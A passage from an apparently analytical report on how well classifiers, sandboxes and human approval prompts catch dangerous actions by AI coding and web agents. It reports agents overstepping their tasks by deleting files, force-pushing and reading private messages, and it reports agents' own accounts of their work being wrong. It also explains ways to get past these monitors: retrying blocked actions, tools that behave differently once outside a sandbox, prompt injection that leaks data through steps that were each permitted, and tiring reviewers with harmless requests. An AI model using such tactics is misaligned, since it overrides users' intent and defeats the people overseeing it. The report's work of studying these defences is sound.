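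A stricter reviewer, which saw the whole conversation but not the command's effects, stopped more of the dangerous commands but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Wu and colleagues then ran each command in a sandbox with no internet access and gave the reviewer a short report of which files it changed and what connections it attempted. If the reviewer refused, the software restored the earlier state. Replacing auto mode's classifier with this method, while keeping the same models, cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9% in the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10% in the more varied tasks.

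This approach combines rehearsal with automated review, and a typical check took only about three seconds. It works less well for actions such as sending an email, whose effects happen outside the sandbox. An attacker could also write a tool that behaves well until it detects that it has left the sandbox, and the tests didn't cover this kind of attack.

Willison had raised a similar worry in August. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running a test, using a tool that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach.

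### Who supplies the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit when their agents stop less often, because customers can give the agents longer jobs. They also produced most of the favourable evidence. Apollo worked with Anthropic on its tests, and Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. In that test, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

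That result is weak evidence about auto mode. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The test is better evidence for Auto-review, since attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded 19.03% of the time without it. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the comparison.

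Willison asked for more independent confirmation, and outside tests by Ji's and Wu's teams gave less favorable results. Both teams chose difficult cases, however, and neither compared auto mode with human reviewers. To its credit, Anthropic published the 17% miss rate and said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

### Shared mistakes and inferred consent

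The agent and the reviewer may also make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same family of models. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study in which Claude models graded reviews by other Claude models, lists as a weakness that models can favour outputs like their own. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents the agent from persuading it, but both still read the same request. The most common kind of miss in auto mode fits this concern. For example, both Claude and the classifier take "clean up the PR" to cover a force-push. The user might overlook an approval prompt, but at least knows what they meant by the request.

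The rules for calling a person don't fill this gap, because auto mode hands control to the user after repeated refusals, and an action that the classifier wrongly allows never reaches anyone. An agent can also try again after a refusal. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried three versions of a dangerous action would get at least one through 43% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal are probably less independent, which would lower the figure. Only a written instruction discourages a second attempt, and that is the same kind of safeguard that failed Summer Yue. A system that also escalated when the reviewer couldn't determine whether the user had agreed would make better use of the person on call, though it would bring back some prompts.

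Automated review also makes it less clear who is to blame. IBM has called the human in the loop "liability laundering", a complaint that fits the clerk with four seconds to review an action. But removing that reviewer doesn't by itself make anyone else accountable. Brandwine's answer works for a company where an engineer chose an agent's permissions and the logs show whose agent it was. It works less well for a private customer whose product switched to automated review by default.

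### Keeping some actions for a person

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode may run such a change without asking, so the user has to recognise beforehand that the task is risky and switch to manual approval. On a long job, they may not know in advance which steps Claude will choose.

A user or company can add "hard deny" rules, which list actions that the classifier should never approve, even on request. Anthropic already applies one to sending code or secrets to outsiders. To do anything on the list, a person has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A team could add a rule against deleting branches from the shared server, but the classifier might miss a deletion inside a script. If the agent has no permission to delete anything on that server, the command fails even if the classifier misses it.

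## Do human reviewers catch dangerous actions?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. They may, but the approval rate can't show it. Let p be the share of prompts that ask for something dangerous. Let c be the catch rate (one minus the miss rate) and f the false-alarm rate. The share of all prompts that users refuse is then

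R = p × c + (1 − p) × f

For Claude Code, the refusal rate R is 3%, or 30 prompts in a thousand. If five of those thousand prompts are dangerous, the 30 refusals could include all five or none of them. As long as dangerous requests make up less than 3% of prompts, a 97% approval rate is consistent with any catch rate c from 0 to 100%. The simplest way to measure c is to plant dangerous prompts.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the software to stop asking about typed commands. Users can't catch dangerous actions they are never asked about, so the catch rate among people who still see prompts would overstate how well manual approval protects users as a whole.

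### One planted command

For its August 2026 experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was being tested.

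Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%, 95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 16%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the counts give little support to the argument that human approval helps because people make different mistakes from models. Adding a tester after auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Presumably some commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. However, the experiment didn't test commands that look ordinary and are wrong only because the user meant something else, where a person has the clearest advantage.

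Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may reflect who was still testing, since people who click fast reach 50 prompts sooner. The low early rate is a bigger problem for approval gates than the drop. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so approval fatigue can't be the main reason they caught so few.

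The set-up probably lowered the rate. The testers had no work of their own to lose, and a programmer who lets a command wipe a disposable test environment might well stop it in her employer's code. Incentives matter in a similar task, searching pictures for rare objects. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

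Other features may have raised it. People who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful, and the planted commands were blatant. Deleting the shared branches, as in the running example, is much easier to mistake for routine work.

The 13.6% is also hard to interpret because each tester met only one dangerous command. About one tester in seven might refuse every dangerous command, or every tester might refuse about one in seven. Choosing reviewers carefully could help an employer in the first case, but not in the second, because no reviewer would be reliable.

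Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether the testers read the dangerous command and judged it acceptable or didn't read it at all. The vendor recorded the answers, which partly guards against bias in a company's evaluation of itself, but the announcement doesn't list the commands.

### Seven oversteps in a simulated day

Yan's experiment, also from August 2026, found a far higher catch rate. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for the 44 people assigned to automated review and 39.6% for the 35 who wrote standing rules. The people approving every action also allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so they were distinguishing overreach from necessary actions. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

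Human approval did no worse than automated review here, but participants still decided every case of overreach under automated review. Yan had a model judge the 18 actions before the study began, and it could only allow an action or pass it to the participant. It passed ten to participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The 53.9% is therefore a second measurement of human judgement.

If the software had blocked every action the model flagged, instead of leaving the decision to a person, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach. It would also have stopped three of the 11 actions that the task needed, a false-alarm rate of 27%. The people who saw the same seven cases after the model had flagged them refused only a little over half. Seven actions are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely, but on this point Yan's results agree with Anthropic's more than the headline figures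 suggest.

The written rules did worst because most of them were set to "ask", and participants approved most of the resulting prompts. The 35 rule-writers faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. A person had explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that ran.

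Access to private information is the clearest example. The task never required it, so a "never" rule would have blocked that overreach without hindering the task, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Before the simulated day, participants had also said whether an assistant should ever do certain things. When an action they had marked "never" later reached them as a prompt, they approved it 24 times out of 56. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, but Yan can't tell. The rules did 20.1 points worse than per-action approval and 14.5 points worse than automated review, though only the first difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

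Some of the approvals that the experiment counts as misses were probably deliberate. Of the 34 people who had to approve or block each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to call, but many travellers would welcome it. Leaving out that one action raises the group's blocking rate to 68%. A participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may also have wanted it. Deliberate consent is a less likely explanation for the 12 who let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, or the 12 who let it read private messages.

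### Why the two results are so far apart

A gap between 14% and 60% is too large for chance, and the experiments differed in almost everything that could affect attention.

| | Anthropic | Yan, per-action approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Dangerous or overreaching prompts | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Length | More than 50 prompts for some testers | 18 prompts |
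| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain sentence with the data, recipient or amount |
| The person's main job | A coding task | Supervising the assistant |
| Caught | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| Harmless actions refused | Not reported | About 6% |

Of the reasons reviewers might miss dangerous actions, rarity has the best evidence. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that started this research, people searching images missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

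People miss rare targets partly because they need more convincing before they answer "yes". *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, searchers find a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms and answer "no" sooner. Eye-tracking shows that they also look at fewer objects, so they sometimes never see the target. Similarly, a reviewer who has approved 200 harmless commands could read a deletion and assume it must be fine, or miss it by not reading to the end of the line.

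By a rough calculation, rarity could plausibly account for most of the gap between the roughly 40% of overreach that people in Yan's per-action group missed and the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed. A rise in the miss rate from 7% to 30% multiplies the odds of a miss by almost six, and the same multiplier would raise 40% to 79%. Reading a sentence isn't the same as searching a picture, so the closeness of 79% to 86% is only weak evidence. Danger is probably rarer in real use than in either experiment. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%, and dangerous actions by a coding agent may be no more common.

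*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised the catch rate, but they also raised false alarms. A gate that gives a reviewer more time may therefore achieve little if the reviewer still expects every action to be harmless.

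Length matters because people habituate, which means they respond less to something that keeps appearing without consequence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that people can pay less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Studies of permission requests on Android phones also found that users paid limited attention and understood little of what they were granting. Habituation differs from the effect of rarity, since a person could stop noticing a familiar dialogue box even if many of the requests in it were dangerous. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like habituation. Yan's participants finished after 18 prompts, so habituation had little time to develop. But length can explain only a small part of the difference between the experiments, because the gap is still more than 40 points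 when only the testers' early prompts are counted.

The prompts also differed in how easy they were to read. A participant needs no training to understand "Read your private messages", and Yan put the tool's technical name behind an information icon. A command, by contrast, may be clearly dangerous to someone who reads it closely but look like the earlier ones at a glance. This difference would matter less to an experienced programmer, but Anthropic doesn't break down its results by experience.

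Finally, Yan's participants had good reason to expect the assistant to overreach. Before the simulated day, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of the questions described an assistant doing something the user hadn't asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an optional add-on, and several of the seven cases of overreach closely resembled them. The instructions also compared the job to supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had a coding task to finish, and the permission prompts interrupted it.

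### What reviewers do when they expect a fault

A laboratory study of finished code gives some idea of how much expectation matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the visible checks fail in another two, and had a silent defect in the last two, where it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read, test and question the code until they were satisfied.

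Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They resolved 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. This drop suggests that a visible failure makes people careful for about one task, but its size is very uncertain because only six people produced those 11 results. The share of defects they resolved also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may explain some of that rise.

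This study tested whether people noticed silent defects in finished work, which differs from answering a prompt about a dangerous action. Participants missed most of the defects even though nobody rushed them and a third of the tasks contained one, so two common explanations, time pressure and rarity, don't account for the misses. Those who resolved a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't, but some of the extra time went on the repair.

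Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so this evidence doesn't support choosing reviewers because they use agents every day.

People also couldn't tell when they had missed the defect. In 79% of those tasks, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yan similarly found that people reported a high sense of control under all three arrangements, including the one that blocked least. So when users say in surveys that they check permission prompts carefully, that is poor evidence that they catch problems.

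### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

Results are somewhat better for people who supervise an agent in a web browser. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data or an extra item added to the shopping cart without asking. Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as an objection.

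Tang and colleagues write that people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. On average, people avoided 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when supervising. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could shift a task's result by nine percentage points.

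Much of the supervisors' success was due to Operator, which in an earlier phase of the study avoided 11 of the manipulations without help and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In those five tasks, where the outcome depended most on the person, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. The supervisors' rate is close to that of Yan's participants. It may also overstate how well they spot manipulations, because many participants stopped the task when something looked odd, and since every page contained a manipulation, a supervisor who stopped every task would have scored 100%.

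Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They tended to look only at what Operator had selected, and they reported noticing fewer manipulations than when they worked alone. One participant said she hadn't seen the other products. But when Operator asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action first. This is some evidence that gates work better than continuous watching, at least when requests are few and concern something as familiar as a purchase.

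### Reports of damaged files

Laboratory studies can't show what happens to people's own files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and the rest describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage.

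Missing or inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't show enough for the user to judge the action (a few reports involved both). In one of these, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which, like "make clean", looks routine but doesn't show what it will do.

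The collection can't give a catch rate, because nobody files a report about a deletion they refused. If users had stopped 99 dangerous actions for each one they let through, the same 290 reports could still exist. The reports do show how review fails, and the most common failure was that no person looked at the action at all. Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure such cases, because it recorded only how testers answered prompts they were shown. In Yan's experiment, only the rule-writers could let actions run without a prompt, and they seldom did.

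A low catch rate at the prompt would matter less if people found the damage later. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Someone who approves an edit without reading it may spot the mistake an hour later in the finished code, which is often good enough if the action is reversible. But in the file reports, most users whose awareness is known noticed the harm immediately, and 40% of the cases with a known outcome were still partly or wholly unrecoverable, so the prompt, if those users saw one, was their last chance to prevent the harm.

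### A field experiment that would settle it

Evidence is still missing on how often people catch dangerous actions in their own work, when they have something to lose and such actions are as rare as they normally are. An agent developer could measure this much as companies test staff with fake phishing emails. Volunteers would agree that a few of their permission prompts over the coming months would be tests. For each test, the software would replace a real request with a dangerous one that suited the task, such as deleting shared branches while the user was tidying up local ones. If the user approved it, nothing would run. The developer would reveal the tests only at the end, since feedback along the way could keep people unusually alert.

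The experiment would randomly assign similar users to three groups. In the first, users would approve every consequential action themselves. In the second, an automated reviewer would block actions on its own. In the third, the reviewer would pass doubtful cases to the user, as the model did in Yan's study. Within the groups that see prompts, some users would see a test once in 50 prompts and others once in a thousand, to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of having a stake in the work. Engineers who know the project would check a sample of the real actions stopped in each group to measure false alarms.

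Distinguishing a 15% catch rate from a 30% one takes about 120 tests per group, at the standard 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 100 prompts a day and one test per thousand prompts, each user would meet a test about every two working weeks, so 120 users per group would give a first answer in that time. Three months would give each user about six tests, which would begin to show whether a few careful people make most of the catches.

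Planting tests makes dangerous actions slightly more common than they really are, and volunteers know that tests are coming. Both would tend to make human reviewers seem better at catching danger than they are, though perhaps not by much. Planted cases don't cure inattention among professionals either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding them to breast screening was no more sensitive than having the images screened twice. A low catch rate in the field would therefore be hard to dismiss. If users caught only 15% of the tests in their own projects, a company could no longer count their approval as a serious safeguard for actions of that kind. If they caught 60% at one test per thousand, the 13.6% result would seem specific to paid testers in a disposable environment, and the case for replacing human reviewers would lose its most striking number.

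## Can fewer and clearer approval requests restore attention?

If reviewers miss dangerous actions because approval prompts arrive too often and contain too little information, developers can fix the prompts instead of replacing the reviewer. They can ask less often so that each request gets more attention, and include more information so that an attentive reviewer can see what is wrong. Fuller prompts take longer to read, so reviewers usually have time for them only if there are fewer of them.

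### Attention as a budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats attention as a limited budget that every request draws on. The model's reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity C, then gets worse with each further one. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls to 0.6 at the 45th and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

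An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, sends those at or above a threshold to a human reviewer and lets the rest run. A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because a tired reviewer approves it. Raising the threshold increases the first kind of mistake and reduces the second. Turan looked for the best balance between them on a set of 125 actions by coding agents.

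| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At C = 25, the reviewer who sees 80 of the 125 actions does better than the one who sees them all, but 80 is still too many. By a rough calculation, approvals given while tired account for about three-quarters of the danger that gets through, even at the best setting.

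In this model, sending fewer requests helps only if the guard can identify which actions need review. Every extra review has at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action, so withholding 45 actions at random would let more dangerous actions through overall. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, about 59% of them would get through, compared with 52% if the reviewer saw everything.

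The study had no human participants. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, in which reviewers don't recover after a break, and labelled the 125 actions alone. Language models playing three personas then labelled the same actions to measure agreement between raters. They agreed only moderately, with the "pragmatic" persona calling 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. The set is deliberately hard, with 83 of the 125 actions labelled as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, a guard could withhold far more requests, so the benefit might be larger than in the simulation.

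The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts can keep reviewers from getting worse during a session, but they can't provide skill or information that reviewers lacked at the start. Attackers can also exploit fatigue by having an agent make many harmless requests before a harmful one.

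### Ways of asking less often

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents and users share security decisions, compares several ways of reducing prompts. An "always allow" button reduces the user's burden most, but it quietly widens what the agent can do without asking. Automatic approval inside a sandbox keeps the agent's reach fixed if the sandbox is configured correctly. Screening requests by risk could combine low fatigue with good security, but the survey found no commercial product using it by May 2026. Anthropic's auto mode also sorts actions by risk, but it blocks the risky ones before involving a person.

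A developer can also choose better moments to ask. To prepare for the experiment on checking partway through a task, *When Should Users Check?* observed eight people using commercial agents. Six were unsure when to check, even though they could take control partway through, and one would rather have done the task themselves than check every step. The researchers therefore built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time spent confirming, finding errors, correcting them and redoing work.

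That objective suits a botched travel booking better than a deletion. If a mistake can be fixed by spending time redoing the work, the best schedule may leave long stretches unchecked. But nobody can redo the lost work on the shared branches, and there is no natural way to count that loss when the schedule is designed to save time. A developer could put a fixed gate before every irreversible action and use the timing model for the rest.

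### Harm built from permitted steps

Reading an approval request carefully doesn't help if the request doesn't show the danger. In the main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Midway, hostile instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file would break the user's instruction only because of the raw rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

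A careful reviewer can spot a transfer to a forbidden recipient in the request itself, but needs the history to judge the invoices. A complete log contains that history, though the reviewer then has to work out which of a dozen entries is relevant to the decision.

The researchers built an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that does this work for the reviewer.

1. A recorder outside the agent's control logs each tool call with its actual arguments and effects. It ignores the agent's own account.
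2. A tracker keeps the ancestry of every file. If the agent writes a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the ancestry L(z′) includes that of every input: L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).
3. Before a consequential action, a monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's instructions. It classes the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.
4. The prompt quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. One statement gives the combined effect, here that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Links lead to the logged events behind it. The reviewer has to judge whether that breaks the restriction.

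The monitor can't decide the invoice case from the file's source data alone, because a genuine file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor also has to check how the agent produced the file.

### Fuller prompts, slower decisions

To test the interface, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how those facts were organised.

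| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description (conventional prompt) | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

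Unsafe approvals were less than half as common with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and the median decision took twice as long. The plain log alone produced most of the improvement, 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points more than the log did, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The study therefore supports giving reviewers the facts more strongly than it supports any way of arranging them. The ledger showed no benefit over the log for violations that depended on several linked steps, as people approved 7 of 30 with each.

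People using the ledger also refused more harmless requests, with a false-alarm rate of 14.2% compared with 8.3% for the conventional prompt. If those rates held in a setting where five out of every thousand actions are dangerous, switching to the ledger would catch one or two more dangerous actions per thousand and stop about 58 more harmless ones. The rates would probably change, because people who rarely see dangerous requests tend to approve more requests of both kinds. The researchers didn't preregister the study, and it can't show how much of the benefit would remain in ordinary work.

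This is still the best evidence that prompt design matters, and commercial products could improve their prompts a lot. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most of their approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, while file edits and whole plans get more informative displays. A command that could delete a shared branch therefore often comes with less explanation than a change to a text file.

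The decision times also show how asking less often could free up time for clearer requests. Reviewers take about as long on one ledger prompt as on two conventional ones, so if a guard withheld half the requests, they could review the rest in the ledger in about the same total time. Reviewers caught 45% of malicious requests with the conventional prompt and 75.8% with the ledger. The switch would therefore catch more overall if the guard forwarded at least 60% of the dangerous actions. Choosing at random would forward 50%, so the guard would only have to do somewhat better than chance.

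### The monitor without the person

The researchers also tested the monitor without a reviewer. They ran two small language models as agents and blocked every action that the monitor classed as a violation or unknown. Out of 120 malicious runs per agent, the number in which harm occurred fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

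People who saw a correct statement of the consequence still approved nearly a quarter of the malicious requests. The two tests used different cases, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, if software has already recognised a violation, asking a person to confirm it mostly adds a chance that it will be approved. The researchers suggest that the gate block clear violations and send people the cases where evidence is missing.

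The number of such cases depends on the quality of the record. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor caught 64% of violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. Blocking the unknown cases then reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%. A company whose tools keep poor logs might therefore send its reviewers many uncertain cases, which are the slowest to judge.

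### When a better display raises false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how employees of a large technology firm check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent calculated how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which affected six people, was that the agent guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Three of the six noticed, but none of them reached the right figure.

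After trying three other designs, the researchers built a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each requirement is marked with a tick, a question mark or a cross, and clicking shows the supporting screenshot or text. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

With the new display, people who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, though the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Accuracy barely changed, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. People who used the same display and correctly rejected a wrong answer averaged only 4.2.

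The ticks may explain some of this. The researchers filled them in by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it. The experiment can't show how often this would happen at a gate, because it had only 12 participants, who judged finished answers and had no action to approve. But any summary that relies on the agent's own account of what it did has the same weakness.

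The ledger avoids that weakness by recording tool calls independently, but its monitor can also make mistakes. Nobody in the approval study saw an incorrect consequence statement, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have caught one. A confidently worded but incorrect statement might do more harm than a bare command because it could falsely reassure people.

Earlier research can help predict which displays will help users. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations made people less reliant on wrong AI answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task themselves, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). A list of the branches a command will delete meets that condition because the user can scan it for a colleague's work. A tick beside "found the official price" may not, because checking it properly can mean searching for the price again.

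Developers could also end up changing prompts in ways that raise the approval rate but reduce reviewers' understanding. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if approvals serve as training signals, training can reward confident, simplified summaries that tired users approve quickly.

### Reasons before approval

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers should have to do some of the thinking before they can approve. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't become their starting point. At high-stakes moments, the software would also prompt them to state the assumption behind their approval or the evidence that would change their mind.

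In the running example, the gate could ask which branches the user expects to lose before it shows the command. A user who types "my old local ones" and then sees a list from the shared server has a contradiction to resolve. Without the question, the same user might glance at the list, recognise a few old names and approve. The answers would also leave a record for later audit.

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues provides evidence for the argument, although it didn't test any such question. Participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. A targeted check produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35, and in five of those the participant misread it. Many of the other checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

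In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Most participants would have honestly answered yes to a prompt that asked "Have you checked this?" Asking what could be wrong, and what result would show it, addresses the step they missed. When participants improved in the second half of the experiment, they targeted their checks better and read the results more accurately, but checked no more often than before.

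Researchers have tested similar interventions, known as cognitive forcing functions, on people who receive advice from an AI. In a controlled experiment with 199 participants, cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such interventions reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But *AI Watchdog* reports that three of these interventions failed to reduce bias in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may also be the most likely to click through a permission prompt.

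Approving an agent's actions differs from both tasks because the requests keep coming. After being asked for a reason a hundred times, a reviewer may type "looks fine" as automatically as they once clicked through prompts. Software can check that the reviewer wrote something, but not that they meant it.

The proposal also takes time, which Mitchell and colleagues don't measure. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, asking for one before each of the 300 actions in the earlier example would add two and a half hours. Asking only before the six that could do lasting damage would add three minutes. Employers have to allow for that time when deciding how many reviewers they need. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if employers add the question but keep an impossible deadline, reviewers may have less time to think about the most serious cases.

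Users may resist even a short question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, people often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. Users who can switch off all permission checks may do so to avoid writing reasons, which would leave them less protected than before. Employers can require staff to answer the question, but makers of consumer products have less power to require this of their users.

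Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help but doubt that any interface can overcome fatigue from long sessions. They would also add breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and plant known errors to detect lapses in attention, all of which still work when a reviewer's own judgement has begun to fail.

### What people have tested

Only some of these changes have support from experiments with people, and few of those experiments counted dangerous actions.

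| Change | Evidence from people | Evidence from models only |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Detection fell over a session, but no group had its prompts reduced | Turan's simulation favours escalating less than everything |
| Checks at chosen points | 48 people finished sooner, with no measure of harm prevented | None needed for the time saved |
| Exact arguments, instructions and history | 80 volunteers approved fewer malicious requests and took longer | None |
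| The same facts organised by consequence | A further gain that may be chance | The monitor blocked most violations without a reviewer |
| Requirements and assumptions with ticks | 12 people were no more accurate and had more confidence in their mistakes | None |
| Reasons before approval | Mixed results for AI advice, and none for agents' actions | None |

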